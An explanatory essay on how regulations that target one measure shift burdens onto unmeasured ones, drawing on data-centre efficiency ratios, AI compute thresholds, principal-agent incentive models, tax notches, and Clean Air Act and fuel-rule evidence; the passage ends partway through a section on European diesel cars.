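# How rules that measure one quantity shift burdens onto unmeasured ones in AI governance

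## What does it mean for a rule to shift a burden?

Regulators often cannot measure the thing they care about, so they write rules around something they can count. People who must obey such a rule have a reason to improve the counted quantity, and sometimes the cheapest way to do so makes something else worse. Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run online services and AI models, are a simple example. Servers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. One way is to evaporate water. Another is to pass outside air through a heat exchanger, which uses little or no water but more electricity, as Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt explain in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (2026). If a rule requires the operator only to cut the energy used for cooling, the operator can comply by evaporating more water.

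Several AI laws work the same way. They attach duties to any model built with more than a set amount of computation, on the theory that computation is a rough guide to what the model can do. They raise a similar worry, that a developer might reach the same abilities while using less of the computation the law counts.

A rule's *measure* is the quantity it counts, such as a data centre's energy overhead. The measure stands in for the rule's *goal*, which is what the rule is meant to protect or limit, in this case the load on the grid and the resulting emissions. *Displacement* occurs when a rule causes a burden or risk to move from the measured quantity to an unmeasured one. A *coverage gap* is a burden or risk that the measure misses but that the rule did not increase.

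Displacement and coverage gaps look much alike from outside, because in both cases an unmeasured harm can grow while the official figure still looks good. Suppose a data centre used 100 million litres of water in the year before an energy rule began and uses 150 million two years later. If its computing load grew by half and its cooling plant stayed the same, water use would have risen by 50 million litres even without the rule, so the rise is a coverage gap. If the load stayed flat and the operator swapped dry coolers for evaporative towers to meet the limit, all 50 million litres are displacement. If the load grew by a fifth and the operator also changed the cooling to comply, 20 million litres are a coverage gap and the other 30 million are displacement.

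Whether a rule displaces a burden or merely fails to measure it affects what a regulator should do next. If the rule merely has a gap, repealing it wouldn't reduce the unmeasured burden, which would exist anyway, so the sensible response is to measure more. Displacement is a harm caused by the rule itself, and in a bad enough case it exceeds the rule's benefit. A coverage gap can be shown by pointing to something the measure leaves out, but showing displacement requires knowing what would have happened without the rule, which is usually the hard part.

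Evidence that a rule leaves a gap is easily mistaken for evidence that it displaces a burden. Onitiu and colleagues show convincingly that operators can keep good efficiency scores while their sites grow, which is a gap. They also argue that pursuing good scores pushes operators to build bigger sites, which would be displacement. That may be right, but rising demand for AI would produce much of the same growth on its own, and they support their argument with reasoning and an illustrative graph, without data on what operators would otherwise have built.

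### What the rules count

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The minimum is 1.0, and a score of 1.12 means that cooling, lighting and other overhead use 0.12 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour of computing. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. It counts direct water, which the site uses, but not indirect water, which the power plants supplying the site consume.

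The computation used by AI models is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of examples. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes, which is more than 10²⁵ for the largest models. Inference is running a finished model to answer a request. Developers can often get better answers by using more computation on each request, which is called inference scaling. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can give the new model some of the stronger model's abilities with much less computation than those abilities first required.

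### Ratios, caps and thresholds

Rules for data centres tend to limit a ratio, PUE, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its servers use. China, Singapore and Germany have all set PUE targets of roughly 1.2 to 1.3, compared with an EU average that Onitiu and colleagues put at 1.36, based on the first EU reporting. An operator can lower its PUE while using more energy. If a site's servers use 100 gigawatt-hours a year and its overhead uses another 30, its PUE is 1.30. If the operator doubles the servers and overhead rises only to 50, PUE falls to 1.25 while total energy use rises from 130 to 250 gigawatt-hours. PUE can also rise when an operator saves energy. If the operator instead fits the original work onto fewer servers, cutting their use from 100 to 80 with overhead still at 30, the site saves 20 gigawatt-hours but its PUE rises to 1.375.

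A cap on a total does not have this defect, because growth counts against the cap. But it rewards any reduction in the total, however achieved. Under an emissions cap on one country's steelworks, a company gets the same credit for installing a better furnace as for closing the old one and importing the steel.

A threshold sets the value of a measure at which legal duties begin, without capping the measure. Laws that single out AI models by training compute use thresholds. If duties start at 100 units, a developer who planned to use 105 has good reason to stop at 99. A developer who planned to use 300 gains nothing by trimming to 250, and one who planned to use 40 has no reason to change anything. A threshold therefore mainly affects developers whose plans fall near it. A dangerous model that was always going to fall well below the threshold is a gap in the rule's coverage rather than a response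 to it. How far above the threshold the effect reaches depends on how easily developers can get the same result with less of the measured quantity, for example through distillation.

### Five routes

When a burden moves, it may turn up as **another quantity**. *Environmental impacts of restructuring the EU’s natural gas supply and consumption* models the short-term measures in REPowerEU, the EU's plan for the 2022 gas crisis. In the model, greenhouse gas emissions fall slightly, but eight other impacts get significantly worse. Two of them, freshwater eutrophication (excess nutrients in lakes and rivers) and ionising radiation, more than double.

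The burden may move to another place. In carbon leakage, the standard example, a factory under a carbon price cuts its output, and a competitor in a country without one makes the missing goods and emits the carbon instead. The burden may also move to another time, as when a plant meets a yearly limit on discharges by storing the waste in drums.

A burden can also change its legal category without moving. When the Nixon administration's crackdown on crime pressured American police forces to show results, some recorded crimes as less serious offenses, which improved the crime figures but left the victims no better off.

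The remaining route is to shift the burden outside what the rule counts. Britain's main banks faced direct limits on their lending, more or less continuously, from 1939. The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the limits grew less and less effective because of disintermediation, in which borrowers and lenders dealt with each other through channels the limits did not reach.

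These routes overlap. Carbon emissions that leak abroad have changed place and usually left the regulator's boundary as well. The route still matters because the fixes differ. A second measure will catch water use that replaces energy use, but it won't correct a crime recorded under the wrong label, which needs a tighter definition and someone to check the files.

### Problem shifting, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

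Environmental researchers call this problem shifting or burden shifting, and they look for it mainly with life-cycle assessment. The method adds up what a product takes from the environment and releases into it, from raw materials to final disposal, and expresses the result per unit of service the product delivers. Its international standard is ISO 14040, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management* (2009) reproduces unchanged. The standard covers the whole life cycle so that analysts can identify, and possibly avoid, burdens that move from one stage to another. *Food for thought* (2026) gives lighter packaging as a typical case, since it saves fuel in transport but may raise emissions in manufacturing or make recycling harder.

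The standard describes the impacts as potential ones and is not intended for use in regulation. It also states that there is no scientific basis for reducing the results to a single score, because the weights are value choices. This matters for any *metric portfolio*, a set of measures that a regulator applies together as separate limits, separate ratings or one combined score. With a combined score, somebody has to decide how many litres of water are worth a kilowatt-hour.

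In *Environmental problem shifting from climate change mitigation*, Wood Hansen and van den Bergh (2023) reviewed 506 publications on problem shifting and counted 128 distinct shifts, from 22 categories of climate measure to 10 kinds of environmental impact. One shift is from bioenergy to water stress, because the plantations need irrigation. Life-cycle assessment is the most common method among the 311 empirical studies, so much of this evidence concerns what a technology does to the environment, not whether a particular rule led anyone to adopt it. Wood Hansen and van den Bergh also find that some studies overstate the shift because they ignore the environmental damage that the avoided warming would have done, which is another case of the missing comparison. Evidence about actual policies is thinner. In December 2025, Adipudi, Kim and Biermann wrote in *The potential negative impact of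 the UNFCCC* that nobody had systematically examined the size and direction of the shifts that climate policies cause. Their own analysis covers 25 industrialised countries.

In this literature, "displacement" usually means only a move in space, and carbon leakage does not count as problem shifting because the harm still falls on the climate. For judging a rule, a broader sense that covers both moves in space and changes in the kind of harm is more useful. Emissions that move abroad defeat the rule's goal, just as a new kind of pollution would offset its benefits.

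Life-cycle assessment can show that a burden has moved, but it does little to explain why people move it. The usual references for that are two "laws" from the 1970s. Goodhart's law came out of his work at the Bank of England. In 1970 he and a colleague found a fairly stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct lending limits in 1971 and steering the money supply through interest rates. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money, which the Bank preferred, grew far faster than the relation implied, and the relation broke down. The relation for the narrow measure, M1, remained stable. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in most developed countries, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as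 its indicator.

Goodhart introduced his law as a joke in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the wording that Goodhart (2006) repeats, a statistical pattern that has held in the past "will tend to collapse" when policymakers lean on it to control something. The more famous version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. In the British episode behind the joke, the money figures stopped tracking incomes. Goodhart's explanation is that the new regime led banks to compete for deposits at such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. Critics blamed loose monetary policy instead. Under either explanation, the law is about a relation that fails, which is a weaker claim than displacement, because it does not follow that any particular harm moved somewhere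 else.

Campbell's law comes closer. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist writing about how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both effects. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints, which corrupted the indicator. They could also raise it through plea bargains, which distorted justice by giving a burglar a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, probably including some he had not committed.

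Campbell thought the problem might be universal, and his best evidence came from Soviet industry. Factories with weight targets made their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, and factories with targets for the number of items made their smallest, so changing the measure only changed the distortion. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Like many others, he assumed that using several admittedly imperfect indicators at once would ease the problem, though he knew of a 1956 essay on performance measures whose author doubted it.

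## When does theory predict that a burden will move?

Many targets do no damage like that in Campbell's nail factories, and economists have worked out some of the conditions under which a target does such damage. Their theory grew out of the study of pay. An employer (the principal) wants several things from a worker (the agent) but can measure only some of them. Much of the later work starts from the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

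Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over teachers' pay. Some Americans wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to respond by drilling the basic skills on the tests and neglecting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a teacher who divides effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking when the school can measure only the basic skills. A data-centre operator is in much the same position under a rule that measures energy savings but not water savings.

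Unlike older models, this one assumes that people do some of each task without any reward. Economists who study a single task usually assume that nobody works without reward, which is harmless when there is only one task. With two tasks the difference matters a great deal, because a badly aimed reward can drive out voluntary effort on the unmeasured task.

### A worked example

Let e1 be the operator's effort to save energy, which the regulator measures, and e2 its effort to save water, which the regulator does not. The two together cost the operator

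½(e1² + e2²) + g·e1·e2.

The number g describes how the efforts affect each other. When g is positive they compete, so that doing more of one makes the other more expensive. When g is negative, each makes the other cheaper. Suppose the operator gains 1 from every unit of either effort even without a rule, say through lower bills, and that the rule adds a reward of b for every unit of e1. The operator will add effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

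e1 + g·e2 = 1 + b

e2 + g·e1 = 1

Solving the two equations gives e1 = (1 + b − g)/(1 − g²) and e2 = (1 − g − g·b)/(1 − g²). The table shows the effect of a reward of 0.5 on energy for three values of g.

| | e1 with no reward | e1 with b = 0.5 | e2 with no reward | e2 with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts compete (g = 0.5) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Efforts are independent (g = 0) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
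| Efforts help each other (g = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

The same reward on the same measure halves the effort to save water when g is 0.5 and raises it when g is −0.5. This is because the second equation rearranges to e2 = 1 − g·e1, so each extra unit of e1 reduces e2 by g units. The operator's best choice of e2 would still be 0.33 if the regulator ordered it to reach an e1 of 1.33 instead of offering a reward.

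Displacement of this kind therefore requires the two efforts to compete, and whether they do depends on how the operator complies. Evaporating more water for cooling saves energy but uses more water. Sealing the gaps where hot and cold air mix reduces the cooling load, which saves both. Operators will often start with fixes like sealing because they pay for themselves, and turn to water once those run out. If so, a mild energy rule could reduce water use and a strict one could increase it. Even without an engineering tradeoff, the efforts can compete for the same budget and maintenance crew. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, the agent has a single pool of attention, so giving more to one task makes it harder to attend to the others.

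### When the harm exceeds the gain

Displacement doesn't by itself make a rule bad. Suppose that the public, too, gains 1 from each unit of either effort. With g = 0.5, the best outcome for the public and the operator together would be 1.33 units of each effort. Without a rule, the operator supplies 0.67 units of water-saving effort, which leaves a coverage gap of 0.67. The energy rule widens the shortfall to 1.00, and the additional 0.33 is displacement. But the public gains 0.67 units of energy saving and loses 0.33 of water saving, for a net gain of 0.33. The operator loses 0.17 before it collects any reward, so the combined net gain is 0.17.

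The public loses from the rule only if a unit of e2 is worth more than twice a unit of e1. If it is worth three times as much, the public gains 0.67 and loses 1.00. In general, the public loses when B1 < g·B2, where B1 and B2 are the values of a unit of each effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward contains the same comparison. In their notation, the public loses when B1 < B2·C12/C22, where C12 is the rate at which more of one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C22 is the rate at which more of the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. In the example, C12 is g and C22 is 1. To apply this test, a regulator needs to estimate how strongly the efforts compete and make the same value judgement between water and energy that a combined score requires.

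The same numbers determine how strong the reward should be. If the regulator could measure both efforts, it would reward each at its full value of 1 and get the ideal 1.33 units of each. If it can measure only energy, and measures it perfectly, the best reward is B1 − g·B2, or 0.5. A reward of 1 on energy alone would raise e1 to 2.00 and cut e2 to zero. The operator's extra cost would then cancel the public's gain, so together they would be no better off than with no rule. If e2 is worth more than twice as much as e1, the formula gives a negative reward, in effect a tax on saving energy. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that where agents can freely worsen their measured performance, the best reward can be zero, even when the measure is perfectly reliable.

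When two efforts are perfect substitutes, which in the example means g = 1, any positive reward for one eliminates the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and a nuisance, while commercial contracts often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder has less scope to hurry at its expense. Baskin reports in *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* that Holmstrom's advice in his 2016 Nobel lecture was "Don't incentivize competing tasks."

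Strong incentives can still work best when the person being rewarded cares about what the measure leaves out. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a company's resources between profit, which is easy to measure, and social or environmental impact, which is not. The manager knows more than the board about where the money would do most good. Strong rewards for profit make the manager act on that knowledge, but they also tilt spending too far towards profit. The board can do best by appointing someone who cares more about impact than the board does and then rewarding profit heavily. A regulator can't choose whom it regulates, but the result suggests that a strict rule on one measure is safer where companies have strong reasons of their own to look after what the rule leaves out, as they do with water where it is expensive.

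Regulators can also limit the competing activity directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that many offices forbid personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. The equivalent for a data centre would be a ban on cooling with drinking water, which would avoid having to decide how much use is too much. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. This is harder to apply to a data centre, since one cooling plant uses both the energy and the water.

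### Distortion

An operator that already makes little effort to save water can still respond to an energy rule by switching to a cooling system that uses less energy but more water. This single action improves the measure and harms the goal, even if the operator's tasks don't compete for effort. The economist George Baker called this property of a measure "distortion". *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by how much distortion and risk they carry.

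Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version with two actions. For cooling, these might be sealing air leaks and evaporating more water. Suppose a unit of either action cuts measured energy by 1, and a unit of sealing leaks also improves the goal by 1. Each action has the same simple cost as before, and the two don't interact. An operator that earns b for each unit of measured energy it cuts will then do b units of both. If evaporation is as good for the goal as sealing leaks, perhaps on a rainy coast, the best reward is 1 and the measure works perfectly. If the harm from the water offsets the benefit of the energy saved, the best reward is 0.5, and the rule achieves half of what a perfect measure would. If evaporation does as much harm as sealing leaks does good, as it might in a desert, the best reward is zero. A single national energy rule could cover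 sites of all three kinds.

Gibbons expresses this geometrically with two arrows. The coordinates of one are the two actions' effects on the goal, and the coordinates of the other are their effects on the measure. The best reward is the length of the goal's arrow divided by the length of the measure's, times the cosine of the angle between them. In the cooling example the angles are 0, 45 and 90 degrees. When the angle is wide, the wrong actions raise the measure, and a stricter target only produces more of them.

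How well a measure directs effort toward a goal has little to do with how closely the two have moved together in the past. A company's earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle drives both, but managers whose pay depends on this year's earnings will still neglect the long term. Gibbons concludes that a measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, whether or not it correlates with the result. Similarly, Goodhart's relation for broad money held until the Bank of England used it to guide policy.

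Adding measures can help. In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele (2007) cites his own earlier proof that a principal with enough suitable measures can remove the distortion entirely. He also describes a business school at the University of Rochester that gave teaching more weight in its evaluations in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly and research output fell. The school may well have preferred the new balance, but the two tasks still competed with each other.

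### Why thresholds produce bunching

So far the reward has grown smoothly with effort, but at a legal threshold it jumps. Economists call such a jump a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, but a couple with $30,001 could claim only 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost $600. An ordinary tax bracket creates a kink instead, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line, so nobody loses by earning a dollar more.

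In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) derive that a notch should create a bunch just below the line and a hole just above it, because people who would otherwise have ended up slightly above the line stop at it. They then look for both patterns in Pakistani tax records. At the upper edge of the hole, a person is indifferent between cutting back to the line and accepting the penalty for crossing it.

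The same reasoning can show how far above an AI threshold the effect reaches. Suppose duties begin at 100 units of training compute and cost $4 million to meet, however far above the threshold a developer goes. Suppose also that falling 5 units short of its plan costs a developer $1 million, and that this cost rises with the square of the shortfall, so that 10 units cost $4 million. Developers who planned to use between 100 and 110 units will stop just under the threshold, and the rest will carry on as planned. If the duties cost $16 million, the affected range extends to 120 units. It also extends to 120 if the duties still cost $4 million but a substitute such as distillation cuts the cost of any shortfall to a quarter. A threshold can therefore begin to affect more developers without any change in the law if substitutes improve.

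A developer that stops at 99 units and accepts a weaker model has complied as intended. Bunching of this kind becomes displacement only if the developer recovers the lost ability by means the threshold doesn't count. Kleven and Waseem found a tax version of displacement in Pakistan, which taxed people as self-employed, at higher rates, once more than half their income came from self-employment. Taxpayers clustered just below half and were scarce just above it, which is strong evidence that some were moving income from one category to the other.

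Slemrod collects cases in which manufacturers designed products to fall on the favourable side of a legal line. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers built a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. After Chile set much higher taxes on cars than on panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. These lines depended on the type of vehicle rather than on an amount. A compute threshold involves both kinds of line, because the law must set an amount of computation and define which computation counts towards it.

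People respond to notches less than the theory predicts. Just above a Pakistani tax notch, a taxpayer could have worked less and kept more money, so nobody should have been there. Yet Kleven and Waseem estimate that about 90% of wage earners in these ranges, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed, did not respond. They attribute much of this to people misunderstanding the tax schedule or not knowing about it. A company spending tens of millions of dollars on a model is less likely to overlook the law, so bunching by AI developers is probably limited by how finely they can adjust a training run.

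Bunching of cases near a line is good evidence that the line changes behaviour, especially if the bunching disappears along with the line, as it did in Pakistan when a 2008 reform let wage earners opt out of the notched schedule. But Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that researchers can't infer anything about how strongly people respond to tax rates from the amount of bunching unless they assume something about how people differ from one another. Bunching tests also need many cases near the line, and there are far fewer AI models than taxpayers.

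### Is the displacement worth its price?

Many economists would accept all of this and still doubt that displacement matters much in practice, because strong rewards sometimes work. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that installs car windshields, where output rose when the company replaced salaries with pay per job. But Gibbons adds that few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

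From 2004, the English health service required hospitals to treat, admit or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a target later lowered to 95%. Critics predicted effort substitution, where hospitals put less effort into whatever nobody measures, and gaming, where only the figures improve. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) examined all 155 hospital trusts and found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

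A later study of individual patients, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), did find distortion. The number of patients leaving the emergency department showed a very large spike right at four hours. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards, where the extra patients received so little care that their admissions look like placeholders to stop the clock. These admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by roughly 5%. Yet the target also cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, and their 30-day death rate fell by 14%. Gruber and colleagues attribute the fall to speed because it varied with the time patients saved, not with the increase in admissions. They had no data from before the target, so they had to estimate what waiting times would have been without it. Their result also assumes that doctors did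 not pick out healthier patients to hurry through, an assumption the patients' recorded characteristics support.

A distorted rule can be well worth having, as the objection says. In the model's worked example, the energy rule moved a burden and still did good. But the four-hour target matched its goal better than many measures do, because fast treatment is itself good for emergency patients. Doctors who rushed to meet the target were mostly doing something useful. An energy rule for a desert data centre may not match its goal as well.

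Kelman and Friedman's result also shows that a finding of no side effects is weak evidence on its own. Often nobody counts the harm in question. Gruber and colleagues could weigh the distortion against the benefit only because England keeps records of every patient's treatment and death. Few regulators have comparable data on the burdens their rules leave out, though factory reports that cover several pollutants come close.

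## What happened when environmental rules measured one pollutant?

Larger American factories must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release into the air, into water and onto land. The agency publishes the figures in the Toxic Release Inventory, which covered 689 chemicals by 2016. The Clean Air Act limits only air pollution, and it is strictest for factories where the air is already dirty. Researchers can therefore use the inventory to check whether factories that have to cut their air pollution release more into water.

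Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, found that factories whose air emissions were regulated under the Clean Air Act shifted pollution into water. Their water emissions rose by 105%, and their ratio of water to air emissions rose by 177%. When the Act regulated one plant, the same company's plants in unregulated counties raised their air emissions by 11%.

### How Gibson compared the plants

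The Act limits six common pollutants in outdoor air. If a single monitor in a county records too much of one, the EPA usually declares the whole county in "non-attainment". The state must then write a plan to bring the county back within the limit, and it tightens the permits of individual plants. In his 2016 draft, Gibson showed that states concentrated on plants close to the failing monitor. Emissions of particulates, the small airborne particles he studied, fell by roughly 40% beside the monitor, and the reduction faded to nothing about a kilometre away. He therefore counted a plant as regulated only if it stood within 1.07 kilometres of a failing monitor, whereas earlier researchers had counted every plant in a non-attainment county.

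He then compared each plant's emissions before and after regulation, and subtracted the change over the same years at plants the rule did not touch. The difference is the effect of the rule if emissions at the regulated plants would otherwise have changed as they did at the others. That assumption is plausible because factories and similar sources emit only about a quarter of the particulates in an average county, so one plant has little influence on whether its county fails. EPA rules also base monitor locations mainly on where people live, and states can rarely move the monitors. Gibson also checked plants that stood near failing monitors but released nothing into the air. These plants had no air emissions to cut, and their water emissions barely changed.

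Air emissions at the regulated plants fell by 38%. Some common ways to cut emissions produce a new kind of waste. A wet scrubber, for example, sprays liquid through the exhaust to trap particles, and the plant then has to get rid of the dirty liquid. Gibson retells a news report about a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over its air pollution and emptied the waste into the Allegheny River.

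The doubling of water emissions starts from a small base, because plants release about six times as much into the air as into water. By Gibson's percentages, a plant that released 600 pounds into the air and 100 into water would end up releasing about 370 and 205. By weight, the extra water pollution would offset a little under half of the cut in air pollution. This calculation applies only to plants that release something into water, and the inventory has about a quarter as many yearly reports of on-site water releases as of air releases. Weight is also a poor measure of harm. When Gibson weighted the chemicals by toxicity, the increase in water pollution was larger but much less certain.

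The 177% figure, for the ratio of water to air emissions, is larger than the 105% figure, for the level of water emissions, but it is weaker evidence of displacement. If a plant cut its air emissions by 38% and left its water emissions alone, its water-to-air ratio would rise by about 61% with no increase in water pollution. Gibson uses the ratio because a plant that responds to regulation by producing less will emit less to both air and water, which can hide a switch from one to the other. The ratio largely cancels out the change in output.

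That level is uncertain. The margin of error in the 2016 draft runs from an increase of about 6% to one of nearly 300%. The increase remains but is no longer statistically significant at some of the other distances Gibson tried in place of 1.07 kilometres. His estimates of air emissions for each of the five years before regulation began are 14% to 33% below the earlier baseline, although he describes emissions in that period as roughly flat. None of these estimates differs reliably from zero, so the gap may be noise. It may also mean that some of the plants were cutting emissions anyway, in which case the rule did not cause all of the 38% reduction.

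The results also varied considerably between versions. In *Dirty and perverse*, Gibson (2014) estimated the rise in the water-to-air ratio at 42%, using a two-kilometre cutoff and fewer years of data. Every version shows a shift toward water, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size.

### Sister plants

The average company with a regulated plant had 1.4 of them, each releasing 8,970 pounds of particulates into the air a year before regulation. It also had 21 sister plants in the same broad industry in counties that met the standard, each releasing 717 pounds a year. A 38% cut at the regulated plants comes to 4,772 pounds. In the 2016 draft, Gibson estimated that each regulated plant raised air emissions at its sister plants by 13%, which comes to 2,740 pounds across all 21. On that estimate, increases at the sister plants offset 57% of the reduction. Using the published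 estimate of 11% and leaving the other figures unchanged, the offset would be about 49%. In the 2014 draft, Gibson estimated a 17% increase and concluded that regulation raised emissions overall.

Companies might have been shifting production toward cleaner counties for reasons unrelated to the Act. To test this, Gibson repeated the analysis for plants in failing counties but more than eight kilometres from the nearest failing monitor, where the Act had little force. Emissions at their sister plants changed by between −1% and +2%, which counts against that explanation.

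The counties that received the extra pollution had cleaner air to begin with and, on average, a third as many people, so Gibson thinks the rule may well have been good for public health on balance. But carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a company emits it, so he concludes that a rule like this would be largely ineffective against it.

### Why an earlier study found no shift

Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, had already used the inventory to look for the same shift and reached the opposite conclusion. Using data from 1987 to 1997, he compared iron and steel plants in counties that failed the standards for lead, particulates or ozone with plants in counties that met them. Total releases of the regulated pollutants fell in the failing counties, with about half the drop in air releases and half in all other releases. Releases into water and the ground,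 if anything, fell.

Part of the disagreement comes from which plants count as regulated. Three-quarters of the plants in Gibson's failing counties were more than 3.8 kilometres from a failing monitor. If one plant in ten cuts its emissions by 38% and the other nine do nothing, the average cut across the county's plants is about 4%, and the average rise in any water pollution shrinks in the same proportion. Another part comes from measuring yearly changes instead of levels. A plant that goes from 100 pounds to 60 over two years and stays there for the next eight has made a lasting 40% cut, but its average yearly change is only about 5%. When Gibson used methods like these on his own data, the estimated fall in air emissions shrank to between 1% and 8%, and the estimated effects on water and land were close to zero.

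Dilution of this kind can shrink a measured effect but can't reverse its direction, so the reductions Greenstone found in pollution outside the air need another explanation. The steel plants may have produced less, which neither he nor Gibson could check directly because the inventory has no straightforward measure of output. They may also have changed their processes in ways that cut several kinds of waste at once, much as sealing air leaks in a data centre saves both energy and water. Greenstone found suggestive evidence that emissions per unit of output fell, which favours the second explanation.

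Gibson's results for metals are inconclusive. In the group he labels primary metals, regulated plants more than tripled their releases into water, cut their air emissions by only 4%, and cut their dumping on their own land by 78%. Plants may have diverted some of the waste from land to water, and it is hard to see why a rule about air would have caused that. The samples for single industries are small, and Gibson treats the differences between industries as only suggestive.

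He also cites two other studies that found no shift caused by the Clean Air Act, one on chlorinated solvents and one on chemical manufacturers. Gibson's study deserves more weight than any of these because it identifies the plants that came under pressure, but it is one study against several and has a wide margin of error.

### Petrol that met the standard

Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog, forms when volatile organic compounds (VOCs) react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight. Petrol gives off many VOCs, and some form far more ozone than others. From 1989 the EPA limited how readily petrol could evaporate in summer. In the most polluted cities it later required "reformulated" petrol, which had to cut VOC emissions by 15% from 1995 and by at least 26% from 2000. Refiners could choose how to meet these requirements.

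Suppose a fuel gives off 100 grams of VOCs, of which 50 grams form one unit of ozone per gram and the other 50 form four. If the refiner meets a 26% VOC reduction target by removing the weaker compounds, ozone formation falls by about 10%. If it removes the stronger ones, ozone formation falls by about 42%. Both fuels meet the target, so the refiner picks whichever is cheaper to make. In practice, the cheaper option was to remove butane, which evaporates easily but is slow to form ozone.

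In *Clearing the Air?*, Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011) tested how petrol rules affected air quality. The rules started at different times in different places, so they compared ozone where a rule had begun with ozone where it had not, and looked for a sudden drop on the starting date. They concluded that the federal standards did not improve air quality. California's own rule named the particularly harmful compounds that refiners had to remove, and ozone there fell significantly, by 16%. The estimated fall for federal reformulated petrol was 2% to 3%.

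In *Localizing Environmental Regulation*, Aldy and Auffhammer (2023) rebuilt the data from scratch and got similar results for the years up to 2003, with a reduction of 10% to 15% in California and 3% to 5% from federal reformulated petrol. After 2003 they found no effect from the federal fuel, because new cars were by then so much cleaner that better petrol had less pollution to remove. California's reduction grew to more than 20%, though some of that may be due to the state's strict exhaust standards.

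The flexible federal rule was at least cheaper. Aldy and Auffhammer estimate that its reformulated petrol added 6 to 9 cents to the price of a gallon, against about 25 cents for California's. Using their ozone figures for the years before 2004, both rules cost very roughly two cents a gallon for each 1% cut in ozone. Using the 2011 figures, California's rule was about twice as good value. The federal rule looks weak by either set of figures, and after 2003 it looks like a waste of money.

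Refiners may not be solely to blame for that. In many cities the supply of nitrogen oxides limits how much ozone forms, so removing any kind of VOC would have done little there. A rule that named the right compounds might have reduced ozone less in those cities than it did in California.

Unlike the failure in Gibson's case, the failure on ozone did not require any burden to move. Refiners improved the measured quantity in a way that did little to reduce ozone, which is the distortion Baker described, and this cost drivers a few cents a gallon.

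Another part of the same programme did move a burden. Reformulated petrol had to contain a minimum amount of oxygen, which helps it burn more cleanly, and refiners mostly met this requirement by adding a compound called MTBE. MTBE leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater. Some American petrol had contained it since 1979, so the rule did not cause all of the damage, but it greatly increased the amount in use. In 1999 an expert panel appointed by the EPA recommended cutting MTBE use substantially, and many states later banned it. Aldy and Auffhammer cite an estimate that the state bans added another 3 to 6 cents to the price of a gallon of reformulated petrol.

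### Diesel cars in Europe

A diesel engine burns less fuel per kilometre than a comparable petrol engine and so emits less carbon dioxide, but it emits more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help to form smog. Engineers can to some degree tune a diesel to burn less fuel, but it then emits more nitrogen oxides, and tuning it to emit less of them makes it burn more fuel.

In 1998 Europe's carmakers promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Several governments also began to tax cars according to these emissions. Selling more diesel cars was an easy way to bring the average down, and their share of new cars in western Europe rose from less than a quarter in the mid-1990s to more than half a little over a decade later.

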